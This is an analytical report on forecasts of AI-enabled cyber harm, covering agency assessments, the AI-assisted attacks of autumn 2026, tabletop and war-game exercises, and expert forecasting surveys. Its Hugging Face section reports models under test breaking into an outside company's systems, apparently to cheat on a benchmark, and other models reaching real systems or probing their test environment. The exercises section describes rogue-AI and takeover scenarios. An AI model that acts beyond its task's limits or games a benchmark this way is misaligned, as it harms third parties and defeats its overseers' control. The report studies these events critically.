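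One of its judgements was that there was a realistic possibility of critical systems becoming more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if defences lagged or did not change. Defences did change, so it will be hard to decide whether the forecast applies.

The Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) was much less precise in June 2026. NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) warned that AI would transform both attack and defence and that "the timeline is not years, it is months". The statement gives no probabilities or estimate of damage, so almost any eventful year could be counted as confirming it. It was meant to get executives to install security updates faster, retire old systems and rehearse for a breach, and it may have worked well for that purpose.

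NCSC extended its projections to 2028 in *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026). It projected that a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure using AI-powered malware is highly likely by 2028, which made headlines in November. (Ransomware locks up the victim's data until the victim pays.) The Straits Times ran the story as *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026), although "highly likely" leaves a 10–20% chance that the attack won't happen.

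That forecast is also less alarming than it sounds, because it could come true through a minor attack that would have happened anyway. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the NCSC managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and the organisations that support it in the year to May 2026. If each of 200 incidents had a 1% chance of being ransomware involving AI, the chance of at least one in a year would be 87%.

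NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, also spoke of "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months, but "a real prospect" is not one of the scale's terms.

The agencies add the most information about attackers' willingness to act. About three quarters of those 200 incidents appeared to have links to states, and NCSC thinks it highly likely that China intends to use AI against British infrastructure. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), NCSC expects AI to change how fast and how widely attackers can pursue their goals, but not the goals themselves. Even willing and skilled attackers can fail. The failed attack on Poland's electricity grid in December 2025, which the UK and the EU blamed on Russia's security service, could have cut off power to 500,000 people.

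### Will adoption and defence slow the damage?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the best-known argument for expecting a long delay between advances in AI capability and their effects. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes advances in AI methods, the products people build with them, and the adoption of those products, which requires organisations to rearrange their work. Factories took decades to reorganise around electricity, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

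Narayanan and Kapoor stress that defenders can use the same hacking tools as attackers. Developers have long used automated programs to find flaws in their own software before attackers do, and better AI makes that search more thorough. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that safeguards inside a model can do much, because a criminal's request often looks the same as one from someone testing their own system. They would put most of the protection at the target, where email filters already guard against phishing.

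Scott Alexander and others at the AI Futures Project replied that AI was already spreading quickly, because doctors, lawyers and programmers had started using it without waiting for their employers to decide. This argument is stronger for criminals, who don't need to get a tool approved and can tolerate one that usually fails.

*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports a related argument from Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at NCSC. He argues that an attacker's AI gets a clear signal, since a break-in either works or doesn't, while defence often has no such signal. A failed attack also does the attacker little harm, whereas a mistaken defensive action, such as an update that takes down the company's remote access, can do the same harm as an attack. A person therefore has to approve each defensive step, and defenders "simply cannot put AI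 to work in the same way attackers can".

Chismon was not responding to Narayanan and Kapoor but agrees with them on one point, since this kind of caution slows adoption in organisations. Here, however, the organisations that are slow to adopt are the ones that need protecting.

The evidence on defence so far is mixed. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that large software companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month. The NCSC expects defenders to keep the "structural advantage" if they invest, because they control their own systems and can watch and change them. This is compatible with Chismon's warning if the advantage takes years to build.

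A patch protects only those who install it, and publishing one can show attackers where the flaw was. Suppose attackers used to need 10 days to exploit a newly published flaw and AI cuts this to 1 day. An organisation that takes 30 days to install patches is then exposed for 29 days instead of 20, or 45% longer. One that takes 12 days is exposed for 11 days instead of 2. Faster attacks therefore cause a larger proportional increase in exposure for organisations that patch fairly quickly, because slower ones were already exposed for most of the time they took to patch.

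### The attacks of autumn 2026

For most of 2026, AI's growing ability to hack was hard to see in attack figures. NCC Group (2026), a security company, counted 3% fewer ransomware attacks worldwide in the first quarter than in the previous quarter. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, the time horizon for hacking would have grown by 56% over three months. Criminals often use older or cheaper models, but a constant lag would only delay the growth in their abilities. As late as 3 November, experts had seen no rise in exploitation to match the large number of newly discovered flaws.

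Three weeks later, NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers were using agent software written for authorised security testing, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Attackers reportedly used one such tool to breach the European Commission in October. The agents were faster, more thorough and cheaper than people working without them. However, they exploited no new kinds of weakness and were easy to detect, and good ordinary security would have prevented nearly all the attacks NCSC had seen.

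The two reports don't necessarily conflict. The agents were mostly finding old weaknesses, such as forgotten keys, so AI-assisted attacks could rise without a surge in the use of newly discovered flaws. Some of these attacks may also have replaced ones criminals would have carried out by hand. NCSC gave no count, so outsiders can't tell how large the rise was or how much damage it did.

Incident counts alone wouldn't settle this. Security on Screen's *NCSC* reports 204 "nationally significant" incidents for the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before, and NCSC's next review reports 80. It would be rash to treat the drop to 80 as a real fall without knowing that the agency classified incidents the same way in both years.

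Percentages can also mislead. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* cites Verizon's annual study of data breaches, in which attackers got in by exploiting a software flaw in 31% of breaches, up from 20%. The increase fits the NCSC's 2025 forecast about where AI would matter most, but the percentage would also have risen if attackers had used fewer stolen passwords.

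The autumn's attacks look most like the last two rows of the invented example, in which more people have access and each attempt costs less. They did not require the abilities of the best models. The timing also suggests that open-weight models may have played a part. RAND's agents used models from early 2026, and in June an open-weight model matched one of those, Opus 4.6, on AISI's narrow hacking tasks. The rise began about three months later. NCSC did not identify the models involved, so the timing may be a coincidence, but a forecaster who had followed the price and ability of open models would have been more accurate than one who followed only frontier models.

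The evidence supports half of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, since familiar defences still worked where organisations used them. But the delay between ability and use was only months, and many organisations had not put those defences in place. In December, NCSC told all organisations in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in frontier AI had changed their risks.

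### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argues that the ability to carry out this hack should have surprised nobody, even if the details were unpredictable. Several independent benchmarks had already shown that leading models with their safeguards off could find flaws in real software and use them to attack realistic systems. In AISI's tests, both GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5 could consistently take over a simulated company network, a task that AISI estimated would require several working days from human experts.

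This argument is convincing about what observers could have known in July about models that already existed, but it is a much weaker defence of long-range forecasting. On Epoch AI's own index of hacking ability, Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol scored far above the earlier trend, so anyone who had extended that trend at the start of the year would have expected such abilities to arrive later than they did. One of the models involved was also unreleased and more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, so outside forecasters could not have assessed it.

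In *The AI Security Landscape*, the Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body, denies that there was a sudden jump. It cites a forecast from early 2025 that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from about 60% to 87% in a year, which proved roughly right. But that benchmark measures software repair, and hacking ability could have jumped while progress in software repair stayed on trend.

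The incident also bears on NCSC's judgement that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely up to 2027. If it counts as such an attack, a forecast of 30% has a squared error of 0.49, compared with 0.09 if no such attack had happened. NCSC could fairly answer that it was assessing what hostile states and criminals would do, and that the attacks it saw in the autumn were automated but not advanced. Its wording, "the development of" such attacks, doesn't make clear whether the incident counts.

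None of these forecasts gave a probability that a model under test would attack an outside company on its own initiative. NCSC and the Five Eyes agencies wrote about AI as something hostile people might use or attack. Dean considered AI that acts against its developers, but the workshop questions were about how capable an AI would have to be before it "will be able to" take over its server or copy itself elsewhere. Dean then discounted the answers to account for better security, but not for the possibility that the AI wouldn't try. *AI 2027* depicts AI systems with their own goals as part of a story, but doesn't give a rate that could be compared with events.

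Epoch AI likewise separates the models' ability to break in from their decision to do so to cheat on a benchmark. The separation is reasonable, but a damage forecast needs both. The formula for criminal attacks includes the attackers' willingness, and the equivalent for accidents is how often a model goes beyond the limits of its task. Even a very low rate matters because companies run so many tests. A model that did this once in 100,000 attempts would average ten cases in a million attempts.

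AISI had reported some evidence of this behaviour before July. After someone accidentally gave a model an impossible hacking challenge, it tried to get into the system running the test and set off a security alert. One case isn't enough to estimate a rate, but it could have prompted forecasters to ask for one. By late September, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all reached real systems during security tests. They used basic methods in most cases, so better forecasts of hacking ability would have done little to predict these cases.

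## What do security exercises with human players show?

In spring 2025, more than a year before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, some US officials rehearsed their response to a far larger AI attack. RAND asked players in a tabletop exercise how they would advise the president if AI agents that nobody controlled attacked robots, vehicles and power systems across the country. RAND did not claim that this was likely. Such exercises are meant to reveal where players disagree and what they don't know.

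### How organisers build an exercise

Organisers first decide what they want to learn. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wanted to know how companies and government would work together after a security incident involving AI, and its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes two exercises on that question. Intelligence Rising, a game about the race to build advanced AI, is meant to explore plausible futures and to make players more aware of catastrophic risks, according to *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024). These aims can conflict, because the most alarming version of a game may not be the most realistic.

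The starting scenario sets the date, the state of technology and the crisis. Each player then gets a role, such as a defence secretary or the head of an AI company. Organisers often withhold facts from everyone, or give some facts to only one team, because people in real crises have to act on incomplete information. Organisers also introduce new events at set times, which force players to reconsider.

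Organisers also need a way to decide what happens next. A facilitator can judge whether an action succeeds, or the players can roll dice or follow numerical rules. Some organisers write the next event in advance, so the players' actions don't affect it.

Findings are drawn from the discussion in a review after the exercise. CISA's *Cyber Storm IX After-Action Report* (2024) covers a large 2024 exercise that was not about AI. It used observers' notes, players' questionnaires, follow-up meetings and problems the organisers found while designing the exercise.

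### One turn of RAND's exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of Robot Insurgency, RAND's rogue-AI scenario. Each run had 11 to 14 players. Exercises in this series last two hours and have two turns.

In the first turn, the players act as members of a National Security Council committee. The facilitator plays the national security adviser, who has called a meeting. An expert tells them that someone has attacked self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power plants. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. The players question the expert, discuss the options that their fictional staffs have prepared, and agree on advice for the president while a notetaker records what they say.

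In every run, the players' advice depended on who they thought was responsible. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent a move against Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help immediately to lock down networks. They could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its help at the same time, so they looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

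The second turn takes place a week later. The players learn that the attackers are AI agents with unknown motives, which have spread around the world and begun taking over factories. This happens whatever the players recommended in the first turn, so the exercise can't show whether isolating the data centres would have worked.

Players in RAND's exercise wanted some things they did not have, including a way to shut down selected systems instead of all of them and an existing private channel to Beijing for discussing rogue AI. In one run, players pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the communications they would need to coordinate a response. In two runs, they considered what to tell the public and disagreed about whether civilians should destroy dangerous machines themselves.

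Someone still has to check such a list, because only 17 of the 50 players were current or former officials and the other 33 were analysts. When players say that the government can't shut down a certain kind of robot, the government may lack the power to do so, or it may have a power the players don't know about.

### Playing out the race to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project's exercise starts in April 2027 of the *AI 2027* story, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen the model. The project says that it has run more than 30 games, and that a game takes four hours and works for 8 to 14 people. Players have included congressional staff, journalists, and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Cyberattacks occur in every game, and most games end with superintelligence. China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few games have escalated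 to a world war.

In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler describes a game in which he played the AI. Each half-hour round covered a few months. Other players took the roles of the US president and the president's chief of staff, and one represented the entire AI safety community. Adler began by rolling dice to determine the AI's values, and the result was an AI that would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity.

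In this game, AI improves at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*, so the fact that most games end with superintelligence is not evidence for or against the forecast. The dice table also affects how games end, since a table with more misaligned results would presumably produce more disasters. Adler points out that a real superintelligence would make better plans than the person playing it. The players opposing the AI may therefore do better than they would in reality.

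Intelligence Rising began in 2018 as free-form role play and gained a fixed structure the following year. Players act as governments and AI companies, typically in four teams, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours. The three lead facilitators told an independent interviewer that theft of models or research secrets was among the most common events. They also said that companies usually stressed safety to governments but often neglected it internally, and that states losing the race often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Good outcomes almost always required rivals to cooperate.

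The designers set out to depict a race, so the fact that players race is not a finding. The companies' double talk is more informative, because it was apparently the players' own idea. But the facilitators wrote the paper, summarising four years of games they had run. A count of the games in which each event occurred would be easier to check.

### Exercises on AI-enabled cyberattack in 2026

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises that RAND Europe, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila ran for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each exercise, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet ministers in a scenario where criminals were using a fictional model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The ministers' government had funded FlowGPT's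 developer, so acting against the developer meant admitting a mistake. In the second turn, an open-weight model with the same abilities and few safeguards appeared, so putting pressure on FlowGPT's developer was no longer enough.

Officials spent time debating whether the attacks were a national crisis, because their governments had not agreed in advance on what would count as one. They had to trust the developer's account of how dangerous its model was. Their agencies also had no general assessment of how exposed critical systems were, which made it hard to choose what to protect first. These gaps would matter in many large cyberattacks, so the findings are useful even if this crisis never happens.

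On 21 July, CSIS, a Washington think tank, ran an exercise in which members of Congress from both parties played the US government in a crisis over Taiwan set in 2027. An AI agent played China. CSIS had trained it on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese hacking operations. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets. Five were traditional, such as ports and railways, and five were connected with AI, such as the software that plans shipments. A side won a target if it had three more tokens there than its opponent.

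The agent first concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for three to five days. Next, it added attacks on logistics software and computer services that the Americans had left exposed. In the last move, it attacked the undefended AI software that forecasts demand and schedules cargo. CSIS says the agent made the game more realistic because it adapted to each defensive choice.

However, the rules made that kind of success very likely because the attacker could respond to the defender's choices. Suppose each side has 20 tokens and there are ten targets. If the defender puts two tokens on every target, an attacker who puts five on each of four targets wins all four. If the defender puts four on each of five targets, the attacker can win the other five with only 15 tokens. Any competent human or machine opponent would have found the gaps. The game may have taught members of Congress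 that shipping software needs protection, but it provides little evidence about how China would fight. CSIS notes that the attack on the ports resembled a real Chinese campaign, but the agent had been trained on such campaigns.

Armed forces have run their own exercises. In April, the U.S. Army brought 14 senior cybersecurity executives to the Pentagon for a tabletop exercise on AI and cyber defense (U.S. Army, *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*, 2026). In another exercise, NATO teams successfully defended infrastructure against AI-enabled attacks in two of three scenarios, according to the think tank FDD (2026). A German officer thought the Ukrainian teams were more creative, faster and better at using AI. NATO went beyond discussion in November, when it added AI agents to a practical exercise in offensive hacking (Kovacs, *NATO's Crossed Swords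 Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training*, 2026).

### Why 43 games are not 43 samples

A single game can reveal a gap, however unlikely its scenario. If no player knows who can order a data centre to disconnect, organisers have something to look into. But how often an event occurs in games doesn't measure its probability in the real world. If war broke out in 4 of 40 games, the 10% rate would only describe how often this game produces a war. A rogue AI attacked in all four runs of Robot Insurgency because RAND wrote the scenario that way. Similarly, the NATO teams' success in two of three scenarios doesn't mean that they would stop two thirds of real attacks.

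More games don't solve the problem, because they usually share designers, rules and facilitators, and sometimes players. RAND found some of its players through recommendations from people it had already invited. It also made small changes to the scenario and the options as it learned from earlier runs. Statisticians can express the effect of such overlap as an effective sample size. If the results of any two of n games have a correlation of ρ, their average is only as precise as the average of

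n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent games. Nobody has measured ρ for these exercises. If it were 0.1, Intelligence Rising's 43 games would be worth about eight independent ones, and if it were 0.3, about three. Even an unlimited number of games could never be worth more than 1/ρ, which is ten in the first case and just over three in the second.

Counting players instead of games makes the evidence look stronger than it is. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), another report in RAND's series, describes ten exercises about an AI-designed virus, with 119 participants in all. The players in each group heard and influenced one another, so the evidence consists of ten group discussions rather than 119 separate judgements.

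Organisers can learn more by changing one assumption and playing again. In one version of the AI Futures Project's exercise, an unusually cautious and competent US government led an international pause, and humanity won easily. When China had those qualities instead, the AI won easily. Each version was played only once, so the difference may be due to the players, or it may be that China had less to bargain with.

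In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues had 580 people play out a crisis between nuclear powers. They varied whether teams could hack the enemy's nuclear command systems and whether their own were vulnerable. Players who feared for their own systems did not rush to use nuclear weapons. Players who were confident they could hack the enemy were more dangerous, because that confidence encouraged aggressive attacks on the enemy's forces. These results don't give the probability of a war, but they are much better evidence about what makes players escalate than a single game.

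### Can role play predict decisions?

Some evidence suggests that role-playing can help predict decisions in real conflicts. Kesten Green compared three methods in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002), using six real conflicts whose outcomes were known. People who only read about a conflict predicted the decision correctly 28% of the time, and game theory experts did so 37% of the time. When groups acted out the roles, their decisions matched the real ones 64% of the time.

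Role play may help forecast decisions because each side has to respond to what the other does, which is hard to imagine alone. But Green tested only forecasts of what people would decide once they were in a particular conflict, not of whether the conflict would happen. The participants also played people with ordinary human abilities, whereas someone playing a superintelligence, or a president who has just learned that one exists, has no real case to draw on.

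Players' own politics can also interfere with how they play their roles. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising found that even Americans struggled to switch quickly between playing presidents of different parties. If players bring their own views into a role, the game can reflect those views more than the likely behavior of the government they represent.

### Language models as players

Experts who can play an adversary are expensive and often unavailable, whereas a language model can do it at any hour and as often as the organisers want. In November 2025, the National Security Institute at George Mason University had ChatGPT play Russia against 15 NATO defence attachés and other senior officers. The simulated crisis began when a Russian drilling platform anchored in Norwegian waters near Svalbard, and the game covered about a day in five turns.

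When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coast guard ships, protested to the UN, banned exports of Arctic oil and released staged footage that made Norway look like the aggressor. This divided the NATO players between those who wanted to keep up the pressure and those who wanted restraint because they feared losing the public argument. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) reports that the attachés and outside experts on Russia recognised this mixture of pressure and deniability.

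They also found the model too rational. It never made a nuclear threat or overreacted, and it raised the pressure in steady steps almost regardless of what NATO did. Wolfe attributes much of this to the organisers' instructions, which penalised escalation and described Russia's institutions in detail but not Putin's attitude to risk. No human experts played the same role for comparison, so the exercise can't show whether they would have been more realistic.

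*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared 214 national security experts with OpenAI's models. The experts played a fictional crisis between the United States and China in teams, and the models simulated the same teams. The experts and the models broadly agreed, but they differed on individual actions, and the models could be more aggressive. When a model wrote out a team's discussion, the simulated players agreed with one another far too readily. Describing all the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the simulated teams' decisions.

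ChatGPT was too restrained in one study, while OpenAI's models tended toward aggression in the other. The studies used different instructions and scenarios, which may explain the contrast. Given this contrast, organisers can't assume that a model will be wrong in a consistent direction and correct for it. Both studies used models that are now old, and newer ones may be better at playing a character. But if a model repeats the same mistake in a thousand games, the result will look more certain without being more accurate.

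### How organisers answer their critics

Critics can fairly say that an exercise's results reflect its designers' assumptions. RAND's organisers mostly answer that they are not trying to predict anything. Girven, writing after 52 runs of nine scenarios, described the goal as "not prediction but preparedness". This is a good but incomplete answer. A hospital can find out that nobody has the key to its generator without knowing the chance of a power cut. But preparation costs money, and a government that can't prepare for everything still needs some idea of which crises are likely.

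Smith and colleagues want players with more varied experience, and they plan to run Robot Insurgency again with some of the missing capabilities added, such as a way to identify the attacker quickly. If players still can't agree on a response, fast identification may matter less than the first four groups believed. The rerun would test a conclusion of the exercise, but only in a scenario that RAND designed.

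The AI Futures Project starts its game at the point where its confidence in the story drops, because it expects governments to consider extreme measures only after that point. This explains the starting point but doesn't justify the pace of AI progress in later rounds.

Even a careful organiser has little control over how audiences interpret an exercise. In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) responds to news that AI companies were rehearsing for a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack, that they expected within 6 to 12 months. Lawson argues that the news media treat such a scenario as evidence of the threat, and that the US debate on cybersecurity has followed the same pattern for 30 years. The rehearsals do not support the companies' forecast, though the companies may have good reasons for it.

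### Have exercises changed anything?

Some exercises have changed their organisers' minds. The AI Futures Project says its games helped inform its thinking. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising became much more worried that a race could lead to war. They also came to accept the idea of China winning the race, especially under an agreement that protected the independence of Western states. Neither group has said how much any game changed its probability estimates. When the AI Futures Project changed its forecast dates in 2025 and 2026, the main reasons it gave were new data and better models.

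CISA's AI exercises had the clearest effect on plans. The first, in June 2024, included Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia. It helped the agency and the companies work out whom to call in an emergency, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). CISA used the second to test a draft guide to sharing information about AI incidents, and published the guide in January 2025.

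It is hard to show that an exercise improved the response to a real incident, and even when an exercise reveals the right problems, they may not be fixed. In 2019, the US health department's Crimson Contagion exercise simulated a flu pandemic that began in China. Officials found that it was unclear which agency was in charge and that the country could not produce enough medical supplies. Both problems recurred a few months later during the COVID-19 pandemic.

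## How accurate have expert surveys and forecasting panels been?

Surveys, unlike exercises, ask people directly how likely they think an event is. Four projects have run long enough for some of their AI forecasts to be checked against what happened.

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at top AI venues. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports between 352 and 2,778 respondents per survey. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the organisers of the 2023 survey wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone who had published at six venues and whose contact details they could find, and paid those who took part. The invitation didn't mention risk, so that people worried about AI would not be especially likely to reply. About 15% of those invited responded. Researchers who had studied as undergraduates in Asia responded less often than others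 and expected human-level AI sooner, so a more representative sample would probably have given slightly earlier dates.

The Forecasting Research Institute compares experts with superforecasters, people who made exceptionally accurate predictions in earlier forecasting tournaments. It ran a tournament on threats to humanity in 2022 and now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) describes the fourth project, a survey about a single year, which AI Digest organised with members of the AI Futures Project.

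| Project | Who answered | When | What they gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts surveys | Published AI researchers | 2016, 2022, 2023, 2024 | Dates for a stated probability, or probabilities for a stated date |
| 2022 tournament | 89 superforecasters and 80 experts | June to October 2022 | Forecasts made alone, then revised after debate in teams |
| AI Digest survey | 421 volunteers, recruited mostly through X and a newsletter | 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 | Values for the end of 2025, with optional 80% ranges |
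| LEAP | Over 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public | Repeatedly since summer 2025 | Values, dates and probabilities |

### Mathematics

The largest miss so far is in mathematics. AI Impacts asks researchers when AI will be able to solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that in 2023 they put this 27 years away, around 2050. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives the December 2024 median as about 2054, so the forecast had, if anything, moved later.

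AI solved such problems in autumn 2026. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) lists two Millennium problems among the year's results, Navier–Stokes (about the equations of fluid flow) and the Riemann hypothesis (about prime numbers). The miss is slightly larger under the definition in *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which counts a task as feasible once a top laboratory could implement it within a year. If AI solved a Millennium problem in September 2026, the task was feasible by September 2025 at the latest, nine months after the survey.

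Researchers could give a median of 2054 and still think a solution by 2026 was possible. If the problem had the same chance of being solved in each year it remained unsolved, that median would imply about a 5% chance by the end of 2026. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), LEAP's founding report, gives a 60% chance that AI will solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040, which implies about 8% by the end of 2026 on the same assumption. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

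This event alone wouldn't prove the forecasters wrong, since events with a 5% chance do sometimes happen. But Todd reports that by October AI had also solved hundreds of other open problems, which is hard to attribute to luck. He says he had expected a wider gap between problems with known answers and problems that need new ideas.

Forecasters also underestimated AI on problems with known answers. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that standard in July 2025. In his LEAP forecast, Todd predicted a best score of 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems with checkable answers. He was more optimistic than most of the panel. The best score was about 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

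### Benchmarks and time horizons

AI Digest's volunteers did much better on FrontierMath, although they answered at least six months earlier than Todd. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the outcomes:

| Measure | When people answered | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research tasks (1 = human expert baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repair | 72% | 88% | 81% |
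| Cybench, hacking competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

(The starting scores for SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath are those of OpenAI's o3, which the company announced while the survey was open.)

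The overall FrontierMath forecast was accurate partly because it combined forecasts made before and after the announcement of o3, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high after it.

Most of these forecasters had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so they were not typical of the public. Among the benchmarks, they clearly overestimated progress only on SWE-bench Verified. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate on the benchmarks as those who expected them later.

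LEAP's panellists answered a similar question between 20 April and 11 May 2026, with far more evidence that AI was improving quickly. They predicted the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The record stood at 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports median predictions of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April. Some panellists therefore predicted a year-end level that an existing model had already reached.

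The experts' median forecast of 3.4 hours, up from 1.5, required 1.2 doublings in the little over eight months left in the year. That implied a doubling time of seven months, which is METR's original estimate for the whole period since 2019. A doubling time of four months, which Kokotajlo adopted that April, would have given 6.4 hours, close to Todd's forecast of 6.

The experts' longer forecast, a median date of 2030 for an 80% horizon of eight hours, is harder to understand. Going from 3.4 hours to 8 takes another 1.2 doublings. If that took three or four years, growth would have to slow to one doubling every two and a half to three years, which is slower than anything in METR's data since 2019. Perhaps some experts doubted that METR could still measure horizons that long, which is a reasonable worry, but superforecasters faced the same difficulty and forecast 2028.

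Forecasters underestimated progress even more clearly in competitive programming. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers the LEAP wave on AI research, which included LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of competitive programming problems. Todd forecast a score of 23% for the end of 2026, well above the average in every group, but the best model had already scored 53% by the end of 2025.

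### Revenue, work and the economy

AI Digest's forecasters underestimated company revenue by almost half, which Epoch AI considers the most striking result of the survey. Part of the error came from the question, whose $4.7 billion starting figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December, the true total was about $6.4 billion. Scaling up the median forecast in proportion gives $21.8 billion, which closes about 40% of the gap. The rest of the gap arose because many respondents extrapolated growth of two to three times a year, while revenue grew about 4.8 times.

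Experienced forecasters made the same mistake a year later. According to Todd, LEAP's superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies may be an overcorrection.

Forecasts of AI use at work have been more accurate. Most panellists expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) gives the experts' forecast for 2030 as 18%, which would require growth of about 26% a year from 5.7%, somewhat slower than the recent rate.

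Most forecasters also expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one. This success only partly offsets their poor maths forecasts, because national output rarely changes much in a year or two and someone who had never heard of AI would have made the same prediction. The prediction is more impressive from people like Todd, who expected rapid progress in AI but still wrote that most of the economy would carry on as normal for a while.

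AI Digest's respondents overestimated public concern about technology roughly threefold. Some of those with the highest forecasts thought that job losses would alarm people.

### Hacking and other dangers

Cybench was the benchmark that AI Digest's forecasters underestimated most, by 20 percentage points. Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations respondents gave and suggests two reasons. Some respondents thought the tasks sounded hard and didn't extrapolate from earlier scores. Others expected companies to keep quiet about high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. This second group confused how capable the models would be with what companies would disclose, and was apparently wrong about disclosure.

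The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were:

| OpenAI's rating | Change | Median probability | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |

(OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, so that question has no answer.)

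The average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three questions about one company's decisions are weak evidence of skill, but the weapons forecast does contain a specific mistake. Many respondents argued, probably correctly, that AI would not invent new kinds of threat, but a model could also meet OpenAI's definition by giving enough help to someone with only basic training.

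Neither the benchmark nor the rating measures damage, but LEAP has begun to ask about it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a survey wave from May and June 2026 that included a question about financial losses from cybercrime. That question will test forecasts of how AI ability translates into harm, on which the earlier surveys offer almost no evidence.

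### Experts, superforecasters and the public

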